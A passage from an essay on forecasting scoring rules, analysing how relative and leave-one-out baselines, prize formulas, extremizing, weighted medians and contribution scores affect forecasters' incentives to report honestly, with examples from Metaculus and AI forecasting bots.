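She can do better still if the platform lets her change her forecast. Suppose a question stays open for ten days and the platform averages the daily relative scores. The others move a fifth of the way towards whatever she reports on the first day and then stay put, while she switches to an honest 80% from the second day. Her best first-day report is 12.5%. She scores badly that day, but for the next nine she is compared with a crowd whose forecast she has lowered to 42.5%. Her expected average score is 0.090, compared with 0.061 if she is honest throughout. The example overstates the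 benefit, since real forecasters would also see her correction and would rarely move so far for one person. Averaging over time at least counts her bad first-day score, whereas if the platform scored only the final forecast, the misleading report would not lower her score at all.

Forecasters also influence one another through their comments. A forecaster who explains her reasoning helps the people in her baseline, so a relative score gives her a reason to keep quiet. Sempere and Lawsen found that the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time after realizing that it was better not to share. The percentages alone don't show that scoring discourages comments, since commenting takes time and many people would skip it anyway.

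Misleading comments could raise a forecaster's relative score even more than silence. Sempere and Lawsen didn't regard them as an urgent problem in 2021, but they point to PredictIt, a betting site where prices have moved after dubious polls. A contract on Senator Debbie Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 after a little-known outfit called Delphi Analytica published a survey that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of her. One remedy Sempere and Lawsen propose is to score a group on its joint forecast, so that its members gain by sharing what they know.

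Metaculus limits these reactions in two ways. It hides the Community Prediction for an initial period on many tournament questions, and it has spot scores, which count only the forecast standing at one moment, by default when it reveals the Community Prediction. A spot Peer score taken then comes close to meeting the condition, since nobody could yet respond to the crowd's forecast. However, people can still respond to comments, and spot scoring gives forecasters no incentive to update after the reveal. A Peer score averaged over the whole life of a question has this protection only while the Community Prediction is hidden.

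Metaculus introduced the hidden period to stop bots from winning money by copying the median. In its tests on two past tournaments, hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have pushed a copying bot into the lower half of the field, even if the bot guessed 50% until the median appeared. Metaculus doesn't hide the median throughout because it also wants to publish useful forecasts while questions are open.

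### Prizes and ranks

The argument so far assumes that the forecaster wants to maximize their expected relative score. People often want money or a high rank, and the result carries over only if what they want increases linearly with the score.

Metaculus's tournament prizes are proportional to the square of a forecaster's total Peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores* gives an example in which forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 receive $762, $190 and $48 of a $1,000 pool, while those with −600 and −1,500 both receive nothing. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

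It fails badly on a single question. Suppose everyone else reports 50% and the forecaster believes 60%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the platform pays a fixed amount per squared point instead of dividing a pool.

| Report | Peer score if yes | Peer score if no | Expected squared positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +18 | −22 | 199 |
| 80% | +47 | −92 | 1,325 |
| 99.9% | +69 | −621 | 2,874 |
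| 0.1% | −621 | +69 | 1,916 |

Her best report is the maximum that Metaculus allows, which pays about 14 times as much as reporting what she believes. Even reporting 0.1%, the opposite of her belief, pays almost ten times as much as honesty. The 621-point penalty doesn't deter her because the prize formula turns every negative total into zero.

Other questions restore most of the incentive to be honest. If she already has a total T and scores s on this question, her prize is proportional to

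(T + s)² = T² + 2Ts + s².

When T is large, the middle term dominates and is linear in s. With 1,000 points secure from elsewhere, her best report on the same question is 61%, which raises her prize by less than 0.01% compared with reporting 60%. With only 200 points secure, her best report is still 99.9%, because a bad result can lose her at most 200 points. So "essentially proper" is a fair description for someone on course for a large total, but not for someone near zero late in a tournament, however many questions the tournament has had.

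The formula that Metaculus used before 2024 had a version of this problem that adding questions doesn't fix. It took the exponential of a forecaster's total Relative score, multiplied it by her coverage, and divided the prize pool in proportion to the resulting weights. The exponential undoes the logarithm in the score, so each question multiplies her weight by her probability for the actual outcome divided by the median's. Her expected weight is therefore linear in each report. If her share of the pool is small and she wants the largest expected prize, her best strategy is to report one extreme or the other on nearly every question. Metaculus based the method on Kelly betting, in which honesty is optimal for someone who maximizes the logarithm of her winnings.

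Rewarding rank can distort reports more than rewarding squared totals does. Suppose two people forecast one event and the higher score wins. One believes 80% and knows that the other will report 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only when the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting anything above 90% raises that chance to 80%, because she then wins when the event happens. Leaving each person out of their own baseline doesn't remove this incentive, since the person with the better raw score also has the better relative score.

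Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analyse forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They show that these forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%, so even well-calibrated ones will look overconfident. A decision-maker who understands the contest can correct for this, but one who believes the reports as stated will be overconfident too.

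At least one winner has described doing something like it. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

More questions usually weaken the incentive to distort forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfectly informed forecaster against 30 others on five numerical questions, using Metaculus's scoring rule of the time. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she was honest, 16.2% if she distorted her forecast on one question, and 17.3% if she distorted two. With about ten questions, she gained much less from distorting a single forecast.

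That pattern isn't universal. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, give a case where honesty never becomes the best strategy, however many events there are. One forecaster knows whether each event has a probability of 10% or 90%, while the others know nothing and report 50%. She is so far ahead that only a run of surprises can make her lose, and she can reduce that risk by moving her reports towards 50%. If she honestly reports 90% and 10%, she loses when more than 30% of the events go against her, but reporting 70% and 30% raises that threshold to 40%.

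The incentive to hedge in this case is tiny, though. With 32 events, an honest report already wins about 99.9% of the time, so hedging can add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of winning. A forecaster would hedge only if she cared a great deal about certainty or worked out her best strategy very precisely. The case refutes the claim that honesty is always optimal in the long run, but it is weaker evidence about what people will do.

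Monroe and colleagues also identify conditions under which forecasters in the ordinary contest report almost honestly. Suppose two forecasters are close in skill and unsure of each other's reports. A small change in one forecaster's score then changes her chance of winning by a nearly proportional amount. Maximizing that chance is almost the same as maximizing her score, so she reports close to her belief. The argument requires her chance of winning to stay roughly between 20% and 80%. It fails in a very long contest between people of unequal skill, because the better one pulls too far ahead. Monroe and colleagues expect the result to weaken with more entrants, since each must beat the best of the rest. They suggest showing less on leaderboards so that fewer people know they are far ahead or behind.

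A contest with one prize can be exactly truthful if it uses a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues first prove that no contest without randomness can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. For a given set of other reports, there are only finitely many combinations of outcomes in which a forecaster can win, and infinitely many reports she might submit, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. Their solution gives each of n forecasters a chance of winning equal to

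1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where the scores lie between 0 and 1. The bracket is a leave-one-out relative score. Her chance of winning is linear in it, so honesty is optimal again, and it stays optimal whether she likes or dislikes risk, because she either wins the prize or doesn't.

The drawback is that skill has little effect on the chance of winning. In the running example, where the other four report 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, the fifth forecaster expects to beat their average score by 0.115. Her chance of winning is 22.3%, compared with 20% for a random draw. With n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n (40% here), even if scores are averaged over more questions. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second method that holds one lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the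 most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins, but honesty is optimal only if forecasters believe the questions are independent. Both methods need a bounded score, which rules out the log score in its usual form. *WOMAC* (2025) develops another approach, based on the fact that contests can be truthful when the organizer scores reports against the true probability instead of the yes-or-no outcome.

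### Who controls the event and the other reports

The argument also assumes that the forecast doesn't change the event. This is a safe assumption for most questions, but a prominent forecast of a bank failure might cause withdrawals. Suppose the bank's chance of failing is 20% if the forecaster reports 0% and 80% if she reports 100%, rising linearly in between. The only accurate report is 50%, which earns an expected Brier score of −0.25. Reporting 0% or 100% earns −0.20, because each makes the outcome easier to predict.

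A relative score can make this worse. Scored on her own forecast alone, she is indifferent between reporting 0% and 100%. If the platform compares her with a leave-one-out forecast of 30%, her expected relative score is −0.03 if she reports 0%, +0.04 if she reports 50% and +0.21 if she reports 100%. She now prefers to report 100%, which makes the failure likely, because a failure also worsens the baseline's score. Her report doesn't change the baseline forecast, but it changes the baseline's expected score because it affects the outcome.

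There may also be good reasons to want a forecast to affect events. Sempere and Lawsen mention Ebola, where different forecasts could lead to different responses and so to different numbers of deaths. The forecast that saves the most lives might not be the most accurate, and no scoring rule can determine which a platform should prefer.

Finally, the proof assumes that the forecaster controls none of the other reports. This fails if she runs another account or a developer enters several copies of one model, because the same party then chooses both the scored report and part of the baseline.

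### Which questions to answer

Even when all these assumptions hold, the result covers only what to report on a question, not which questions to enter. That choice depends on how the platform adds up the relative scores.

If a platform ranks forecasters by their average margin over the crowd, a good forecaster should skip questions on which she expects to do worse than her usual margin. Suppose the crowd gives an event 5% and she knows it won't happen. Reporting 0% would beat the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. If her average margin is 0.05, answering would lower it, so she skips the question and the platform loses a perfect forecast. Sempere and Lawsen note that this isn't always bad, because it sends forecasters to questions where the crowd has more to learn.

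If the platform adds up the scores and gives zero for a skipped question, a forecaster should answer every question, including those she knows nothing about. With an average-of-scores baseline, copying the mean of the others' forecasts never gives a negative relative score. If those forecasts are 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, a copied 50% earns +0.025 whether or not the event happens. If the baseline is instead the score of the mean forecast, copying earns exactly zero. Copying is consistent with the exclusion result, since someone with no information of her own may honestly believe the crowd. But Sempere and Lawsen warn that copied forecasts can make the crowd slow to respond to news, because the people who submit them tend not to update them.

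One proposal is to treat a forecaster as if she had reported the community median on each question until she makes her own forecast, and then to average over all questions, including any she skips. This removes the incentive to avoid hard questions or to copy the median by hand. It also gives no special reward to the first forecasters, who have no crowd to consult.

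## Weighted and extremized baselines

Few published crowd forecasts are plain averages. Platforms may weight some forecasters more than others, drop outliers, or extremize the result by pushing it away from 50%. A leave-one-out baseline can use all of these adjustments and still reward honest reporting, but only if the platform excludes the scored forecaster from every step, including setting the weights and the extremizing factor.

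### Removing one report from a weighted mean

Suppose the combined forecast A is a weighted mean in which the scored forecaster's report p has weight w. Then A = wp + (1 − w)b, where b is the weighted mean of everyone else's forecasts, with their weights scaled up to add to one. Solving for b gives

b = (A − wp)/(1 − w).

In the running example, the fifth forecaster reports 0.8 with a weight of 0.2 and the combined forecast A is 0.56, so the forecaster's baseline is b = (0.56 − 0.16)/0.8 = 0.5. A platform that stores A and each person's report and weight can compute each baseline this way without averaging the forecasts again.

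The formula recovers b for any p, but b itself must not depend on p. This requires that the other forecasters' weights, relative to one another, not depend on p, though her own weight may. For example, if the platform halves her weight whenever she reports an extreme forecast and scales up everyone else's in proportion, b stays the same.

A two-member pool always meets this condition. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built on language models at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1,610 questions from a liquid prediction market, the mean squared error was 0.126 for the system, 0.111 for the market price, and 0.106 for a weighted mean of the two with about a third of the weight on the system. If the system were scored against that combination with its own forecast removed, the baseline would be the market price, however the weights had been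 fitted, because with only one other member there are no relative weights for the system's report to affect.

Recency weights come close to meeting the condition. Metaculus has ordered the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and given the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. The newest of five forecasts then has a weight of 0.32, and the newest of a hundred has 0.054, more than five times an equal share. These weights depend on when a forecaster reports, not what she reports, so they give her no reason to misstate her belief, but she can slightly change her baseline through timing. Suppose the baseline is a weighted mean and the four other forecasts, from oldest to newest, are 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%. If her report is the oldest of the five, subtracting it leaves a baseline of 54.6%. If she resubmits the same number, the others each move down one place and the baseline becomes 55.5%. Ranking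 the other four as if she had never taken part removes the difference.

### How a report leaks back

Trimming outliers causes a more serious leak. Suppose the platform drops the highest and lowest of the five forecasts and averages the remaining three, leaving out the scored forecaster's own if it is among them. The others again forecast 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, and she believes the probability is 80%.

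If she honestly reports 80%, the platform drops her forecast and the 30%, so her baseline is the mean of the remaining 40%, 60% and 70%, or 56.7%. If she reports 69%, the platform drops the 70% instead of her forecast. It then subtracts her forecast from the average, which leaves a baseline of 50%. Reporting 69% raises her expected relative Brier score from 0.054 to 0.078 because it removes a competitor who agreed with her from the baseline. To prevent this, the platform should set her forecast aside before trimming the other four, which gives a baseline of 50% whatever she reports.

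Weights based on distance from the consensus let a forecaster's own report affect her baseline in much the same way. Suppose forecasts within 15 percentage points of the mean count double. When the fifth forecaster reports 80%, the mean is 56%, so the forecasts of 60% and 70% count double. When she reports 74%, the mean is 54.8%, so the 40% forecast counts double instead of the 70%. Her baseline drops from 55% to 50%, even though the platform gives her own forecast no weight in it.

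A platform might also choose its extremizing factor from the spread of the forecasts, perhaps on the theory that people who disagree hold different evidence, so their combined forecast should be more extreme. Suppose four forecasters say 60%, a fifth believes 80%, and the platform multiplies the others' log-odds by 1 plus five times the range of all five forecasts. If she reports 80%, the range is 0.2, the factor is 2, and her baseline is 69.2%. If she reports 74%, the factor falls to 1.7 and the baseline to 66.6%, which raises her expected relative score by about a quarter, from 0.0116 to 0.0144. Her report affects the baseline through the range, even though the formula averages only the other four forecasts.

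Fitting a curve to the crowd can have the same effect. Until late 2023, Metaculus's main score was a points system based partly on hypothetical bets between each player and every other player. In the simplest version Metaculus describes, a player who forecasts a higher probability than an opponent's 40% wins 0.6 if the event happens and loses 0.4 if it doesn't. To save computing time, Metaculus replaced the list of opponents' forecasts with a fitted beta distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1 defined by two parameters.

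Against a list of separate opponents, a player gets the same score for every report between two neighbouring forecasts, so the bets are proper but not strictly proper. The curve had one advantage, which is that it is smooth and has no such gaps. In Metaculus's description, the curve represents the other players' forecasts, which is safe if the platform fits a new curve for each player. Fitting one curve to everybody would take less computation, but each player's report would then help to set both parameters. An honest player expects to win, on average, the distance between her belief and her opponents' forecasts, so she gains from moving the curve away from her belief. In the running example, she would do that by moving her report towards the others, as she does against an ordinary mean that includes her.

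### Weights learned from earlier scores

Weights based on track record depend on earlier questions, so a forecaster's report on the current question doesn't affect the current weights. However, it can affect the weights on later questions if the track record consists of peer-relative scores.

Suppose N people answer a question, and one misreports and lowers her own score by d. Her score makes up 1/(N − 1) of every other person's leave-one-out average, so each of them gains d/(N − 1). If everybody answered the question, the others all gain the same amount. Whether this changes their relative weights depends on how the platform turns scores into weights.

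With exponential weights, each person's weight is proportional to e^(ηT), where T is their total score and η is a positive constant. Adding the same amount to every total multiplies every weight by the same number, so the weights are unchanged once the platform scales them to add up to one. This isn't true of weights based on squares or cut-offs. In the table, four other forecasters have totals of +30, +10, −5 and −15. The scored forecaster then loses 40 points, roughly the effect of reporting 54% instead of 80% on an event that happens, and each of the other four gains 10. The last column shows her baseline on the next question if the four then report 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%.

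| Weighting method | Weights before | Weights after | Baseline before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, e^(T/20) | 61%, 22%, 11%, 6% | 61%, 22%, 11%, 6% | 38.0% and 38.0% |
| Square of positive totals | 90%, 10%, 0%, 0% | 79%, 20%, 1%, 0% | 31.0% and 32.3% |
| Equal weight for anyone above zero | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 33%, 33%, 33%, 0% | 35.0% and 43.3% |

Metaculus already uses squared positive totals to divide prize money. If somebody reused them as weights in a baseline, a forecaster's own forecast would affect the baseline they are scored against, through the weights. The cut-off at zero is a bigger problem here than the squaring, because a 10-point gain brings a third person into the crowd.

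Exponential weights keep the same proportions when everyone's total rises equally, but not when some people skip questions. If a sixth forecaster didn't answer the earlier question, his total stays the same while the other four gain 10 points. With weights of e^(T/20), where T is a forecaster's total, each of those four weights rises about 65% relative to his.

These effects are probably too small to tempt anyone on a large platform. A forecaster would have to accept a lower score now to move a later baseline, and guess who will answer the later question and in which direction they will be wrong. With a hundred forecasters, giving up 40 points gives each of the others only 0.4 points. The incentive is stronger in a small contest that reuses its weights for many questions. A platform can avoid the problem by basing weights on scores that don't depend on other forecasters, such as Metaculus's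 Baseline score, or by recalculating the other forecasters' records without the forecaster being scored.

Some methods learn weights from the same forecasts they combine. Wang and colleagues estimate people's skill before any question has resolved, by comparing each person's forecasts with everybody else's. For each event, they combine only the forecasts of the top ten people or the top tenth of the group, whichever is larger. On 14 sets of human forecasts, this was significantly and consistently more accurate than existing methods that also do without outcomes. A forecaster's reports affect who looks skilled, and if she is selected, she can keep somebody else out. This hardly matters for producing an accurate forecast, which is what the method was designed to do, but it would matter in a baseline used to score her. A platform that used the method this way would have to repeat both the skill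 estimates and the selection for each person it scored, without that person's forecasts.

### Extremizing after exclusion

The subtraction formula fails if the platform applies it after extremizing. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.9 with a weight of 0.2 and everyone else reports 0.6. The weighted mean is 0.66, and doubling its log-odds gives a published forecast of 0.790. Subtracting her report from the published forecast gives

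(0.790 − 0.2 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.763.

But the others forecast 0.6, and doubling the log-odds of 0.6 gives 0.692. Subtracting 0.2 × 0.9 from the published forecast leaves part of her contribution in, because extremizing magnified it along with everyone else's.

The error changes her score and her incentives. If she believes 0.9 and reports it, her expected relative Brier score should be 0.043, but with the subtracted baseline it is only 0.019. Because that baseline still depends on her report, she maximizes her expected score by reporting about 0.88.

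The platform should therefore remove her forecast first, then average the rest, then extremize. If it has kept only the published number, it can sometimes still calculate her baseline from that. Halving the log-odds of 0.790 recovers the mean of 0.66, the subtraction formula then gives 0.6, and doubling the log-odds of that gives 0.692. This works only if the extremizing factor is known, her forecast didn't affect it, and the published number wasn't capped. If it was capped at 99%, say, many different means could have produced it. Rerunning the whole calculation on the other forecasts avoids having to check these conditions.

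Extremizing also increases the distortion from including a forecaster in her own baseline. One common method averages the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor a. If her log-odds rise by 1, the combined log-odds rise by a × w, where w is her weight in the average. In a pool of ten equally weighted forecasters, this effective self-weight is 0.10 without extremizing and 0.25 with a factor of 2.5.

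The effect on her best report follows directly. Under the log score, it satisfies

q − p = aw(q − m),

where q is her belief and m is the published forecast. This is the condition derived earlier for a normalized geometric mean, with aw in place of w. Suppose she believes 80% and the nine others say 50%. Without extremizing, her best report is 77.3%, which raises her expected relative score from 15.4 to 15.6 in Metaculus's units. With a factor of 2.5, it is 74.1%, which raises her expected score from 10.4 to 11.3. An incentive that was barely worth noticing in a group of ten is now worth almost 9% of her score.

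Leaving a forecaster out of the baseline reduces her effective self-weight to zero, whatever the extremizing factor, so a badly chosen factor doesn't affect her incentive to report honestly. Suppose the others' forecasts average 60% and she agrees with them. The table shows her expected score against their extremized forecast under different factors.

| Extremizing factor | Baseline | Expected relative Brier score if she reports 60% | Expected relative Brier score if she reports 70% |
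|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.0000 | −0.0100 |
| 2 | 69.2% | +0.0085 | −0.0015 |
| 3 | 77.1% | +0.0294 | +0.0194 |
| 4 | 83.5% | +0.0552 | +0.0452 |

Moving to 70% always lowers her score by 0.01, whatever the extremizing factor, but the score itself depends heavily on that factor. If 60% is right, a factor of 4 gives her a sizable positive score for repeating everyone else's forecast. So a positive score against an extremized baseline may show only that the platform extremized too much. It is safe to compare two people who faced the same baseline, but the sign of either score is weak evidence of skill until someone has checked that the extremized forecast is well calibrated.

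### Medians

A leave-one-out median can't be calculated from the published median and the removed forecast alone, because it also depends on the forecasts on either side of the published median. The platform needs the full list of forecasts.

Leaving out one forecaster can change the baseline a lot in a small group. In an example from Metaculus's general FAQ, Alex says 80%, Bailey says 60% and Cedar says 20%, so the median is 60%. Without Alex it would be 40%, without Bailey 50% and without Cedar 70%. Bailey's forecast is the published median, so it would score zero against that median whatever the outcome, but the leave-one-out version would compare it with 50%.

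Medians make extremizing simpler. Multiplying log-odds never changes the order of the forecasts, so with an odd number of equally weighted forecasts, a platform gets the same result whether it extremizes before or after taking the median. With a mean, the two results generally differ. Medians also need no separate rule for trimming outliers, which removes one of the leaks above.

A weighted median is the forecast at which the running total of the weights, starting from the lowest forecast, reaches half their sum. A small change in the weights usually doesn't change the median, but occasionally moves it to a neighboring forecast, which may be far away. A leak into the weights that shifts a weighted mean by half a point could therefore leave a weighted median unchanged or shift it by twenty points.

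### When the less accurate forecaster scores higher

Even a correctly calculated leave-one-out baseline has a drawback when the weights are unequal. Suppose one forecaster with a weight of 0.05 says 80%, another with a weight of 0.5 says 78%, and the rest, with a combined weight of 0.45, say 40%. If the event happens, the forecaster who said 80% was slightly more accurate than the one who said 78%.

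The weighted mean of all the forecasts is 61%. Without the 80% forecast it is 60%, and without the 78% forecast it is 44%. The forecaster who gave 80% is more accurate and beats her baseline by 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12, while the one who gave 78% beats his by 0.314 − 0.048 = 0.265. He scores more than twice as much because his heavily weighted forecast is left out of his baseline but included in hers.

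If both of them believe what they report, he expects to earn about 0.116 and she expects about 0.04, so his score wasn't due only to luck in the event happening. If it hadn't happened, he would have been the more accurate of the two but scored −0.415 against her −0.28. His heavy weight magnifies his score in both directions.

On a yes/no question, a leave-one-out mean with equal weights can't reverse the order of two forecasters. The one who gave the actual outcome more probability has both the better score and the easier baseline, because the mean of the remaining forecasts gives that outcome less probability. Reversals require unequal weights, and with small weights they occur only between people whose forecasts were close. A weight of 0.5 is extreme, but the recency weights above give the newest of five forecasters 0.32.

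Other baselines handle the same case differently.

| Baseline, if the event happens | Said 80%, weight 0.05 | Said 78%, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out weighted mean | +0.120 | +0.265 |
| Leave-one-out weighted median | +0.008 | +0.312 |
| Leave-one-out weighted average of scores | +0.156 | +0.280 |
| Weighted mean, everyone included | +0.112 | +0.104 |
| Weighted average of scores, everyone included | +0.148 | +0.140 |

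The median baseline gives her the lowest score. His 78% is still the median after her forecast is removed, so she gets almost nothing for a forecast that was nearly perfect by the group's standards. Removing his forecast lowers the median to 40%.

Both baselines that include everyone keep the right order, because the same number is subtracted from every score. The weighted mean still rewards shading. The weighted average of scores doesn't, provided the weights are fixed before anyone reports. Including a forecaster's own score only multiplies her leave-one-out result by 1 − w, where w is her weight, or by (N − 1)/N when the weights are equal. So a platform that wants unequal weights, honest reports and a fair ranking on each question can subtract one weighted average of scores from everyone's score. The drawback is that the baseline is no longer the score of any forecast the platform could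 publish.

A platform could also keep its leave-one-out baseline for incentives but rank people who answered the same questions by their raw scores. This fails if the ranking decides who gets paid. The baseline then no longer affects incentives, and forecasters may gain by misreporting to improve their chance of finishing near the top, even though the raw scores are proper.

### What platforms and AI forecasters use

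Metaculus, the largest of these platforms, deprecated its weighted and extremized forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a mean squared error of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the simpler Community Prediction, which Metaculus still uses. One year's results can't settle which method is better, but 0.001 is a small improvement for a system with so many fitted parts. Metaculus also excludes bots from its crowd forecasts by default, so when a bot is compared with the Community Prediction, the baseline already omits the bot's own forecast.

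AI forecasters, by contrast, rely heavily on combining and extremizing. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, 86% of the winning bots in the fall 2025 tournament combined several forecasts for each question. The highest-placed open-source bot, which came ninth, uses a median by default. The synthesis also recommends Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to correct new forecasts. In its simplest form, it multiplies the log-odds by a constant, which extremizes the forecasts of a system that is too cautious. In one of the analyses, Platt scaling reduced the bots' mean squared error on yes/no questions by 0.016. However, 38% of the winners capped their predictions at a minimum and maximum.

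Alur and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of these methods. Their system makes ten separate forecasts for each question. They tested several ways of combining and correcting these forecasts on one round of ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
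| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Average log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Platt scaling with a fixed factor of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling fitted to the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1104 |

The mean, trimmed mean and median perform almost identically, and extremizing helps much more than the choice among them. The last three rows are the most useful for designing a baseline. Fitting the factor to the same benchmark improved on the fixed √3, a value taken from earlier theoretical work, by only 0.0005. For that fit, Alur and colleagues left out the question being tested, so that its outcome couldn't influence its own forecast, but they didn't leave out a forecaster. Fitting the factor to other questions gave a worse result than not fitting it. A platform could therefore fix its factor in advance, which would close one of the leaks described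 above, and probably lose very little accuracy.

That conclusion rests on ten runs of one system, which resemble one another more than ten people would. The best factor also differs between groups. Alur and colleagues found that 2.27 worked best for their system and 1.72 for a panel of superforecasters, people chosen for their exceptional forecasting records. Wang and colleagues use 2 for human crowds, following an earlier study's recommendation. √3 is still a reasonable default, and a poorly chosen factor affects only the level of the scores, as the table of factors above shows.

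Learned weights seem even less stable than learned factors. When Alur and colleagues combined their system with market prices, the best weight on the system was 0.33 for the liquid-market questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.47. On ForecastBench's market questions, the best weight was 0.87, and the combination was less accurate than the system alone. A baseline that uses such weights could change considerably depending on the questions used to fit them.

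Averaging inside a bot does not create a leak in the platform's baseline, because the platform receives only one probability, p, whatever weights and factors the bot used to reach it. Exclusion becomes a problem only when the platform combines forecasts from different entrants.

Extremizing only one side of a comparison can change which side appears to win. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system with a mean squared error of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. Before Platt scaling, the system's error was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's, and nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd. An informal attempt to reproduce the result on other questions failed. Alur and colleagues also extremized the superforecasters' predictions by a range of factors, and their system remained slightly ahead even with the factor that most helped the superforecasters.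 However, their test used questions that had already resolved. In the live comparisons that *AI forecasting in 2026* reports, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the best bots every time.

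## Leaving one out to measure contribution, set a target or train a model

A platform can also leave a forecaster out of a crowd to measure how much she improves it, or to build a target for her to match. Both calculations resemble a leave-one-out baseline, but neither is guaranteed to reward honest reporting. AI developers subtract a nearly identical baseline when they train forecasting models. This subtraction is harmless, but a division that often follows it pushes the models' forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

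### Measuring contribution

A forecaster's contribution score is the crowd forecast's score with her included minus its score with her left out. Budescu and Chen proposed a measure of this kind in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015) to find the people whose forecasts should get the most weight. *The Wisdom of a Kalman Crowd* (2019) cites that paper and a 2016 follow-up that tested the robustness of the "contribution-weighted model".

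Contribution and relative accuracy can have opposite signs. On Alur and colleagues' liquid-market questions, their system's relative score against the market price was −0.015, but its contribution to the best weighted mean of its forecasts and the price was +0.005. Its forecasts contained some information that the price lacked, although 0.005 is probably slightly too high, because Alur and colleagues chose the weight that worked best on those same questions.

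As a payment rule, contribution has a serious flaw. As before, let m = wp + (1 − w)b be the crowd's forecast when her report p has weight w and the others average b. Her contribution is

S(m, x) − S(b, x).

The second term is a leave-one-out baseline, and her report can't change it. But the first term scores m instead of p, so she wants m to equal her belief q. That requires a report of

p = b + (q − b)/w.

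In the running example, q is 0.8, b is 0.5 and w is 0.2, so her ideal report is 2.0. Reports can't exceed 100%, so she reports 100%. The crowd's forecast rises to 60%, and her expected contribution under the Brier score is 0.050, compared with 0.032 if she honestly reports 80%. Excluding her from the baseline can't remove this incentive to exaggerate, because the platform scores her report only through the aggregate.

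With a contribution score, a larger crowd makes the exaggeration worse. The forecaster's ideal report is 110% in a crowd of two and 3,050% in a crowd of a hundred, because each person in a large crowd moves its forecast so little that there is little risk of moving it too far. By contrast, if a mean-forecast baseline includes her own report, her incentive to shade it almost disappears among a hundred people.

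Now suppose all five forecasters receive contribution scores, know one another's reports and keep their original beliefs of 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The only stable set of reports is 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% and 100%. The crowd's forecast is then 60%, which matches the third forecaster's belief. The others would like to move it closer to their own beliefs, but their reports are already at the limits. The mean isn't far from the 56% that honest reports would give, but the individual reports show little about each person's belief beyond which side of the crowd's forecast it was on.

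Honesty can be optimal if the crowd's forecast combines everyone's evidence correctly. Suppose forecasters start from 50%, receive independent evidence, and know that the platform will add up their log-odds. If two of them each report 80%, the crowd's forecast is 94%, which is what either would believe after seeing both pieces of evidence. Neither gains by exaggerating if the other is honest. Real forecasters read much of the same news, though, so adding up their log-odds would count that news several times.

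Another exception is a crowd forecast that each new report replaces entirely, so w is 1 and the ideal report is q. Robin Hanson's market scoring rules for prediction markets pay each trader the score of her new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced.

A researcher who only wants to know who improves a crowd's forecast can more simply pay people for their own accuracy and calculate their contributions afterwards.

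### Matching the other forecasters

A platform may want to score forecasters before a question resolves, or to reduce the effect of luck when a score depends on a single yes-or-no outcome. It could do both by scoring each forecaster's probability p against the others' combined forecast B, with a score of −(p − B)². She then maximizes her expected score by reporting the value she expects B to have. If she believes the probability is 80% but knows that B is 50%, her best report is 50%.

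Her best report is b whether or not the target includes her own report. If it does, the target is m, and p − m equals (1 − w)(p − b), so including her report only shrinks the distance by a constant factor.

Her expectation of B equals her own belief if the crowd's forecast is well calibrated and uses everything she knows. Suppose she has seen one poll, and the others have seen that poll and three more. She can't predict which way the extra polls will move them, so her best guess at their forecast is her own probability. But if she has seen a poll that they haven't, she scores better by ignoring it. A peer target therefore works best for people who know less than the crowd, and it discourages those who could improve the crowd's forecast from using what they know.

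Forecasters who are equally well informed should also shade their reports. Suppose everyone starts from 50% and privately receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. A forecaster whose signal points to "yes" believes 80%. She thinks each of the others has a 68% chance of having received the same signal, so if they report honestly, she expects their average to be 60.8% and should report that. If the others reason the same way, her best report falls to 53.9%, and after another round to 51.4%. Further rounds bring every report closer to 50% whatever the forecaster's signal, and if everyone reports 50%, the platform learns nothing. If everyone instead reported some other number, such as 70%, regardless of their signal, no one would gain by changing their report either.

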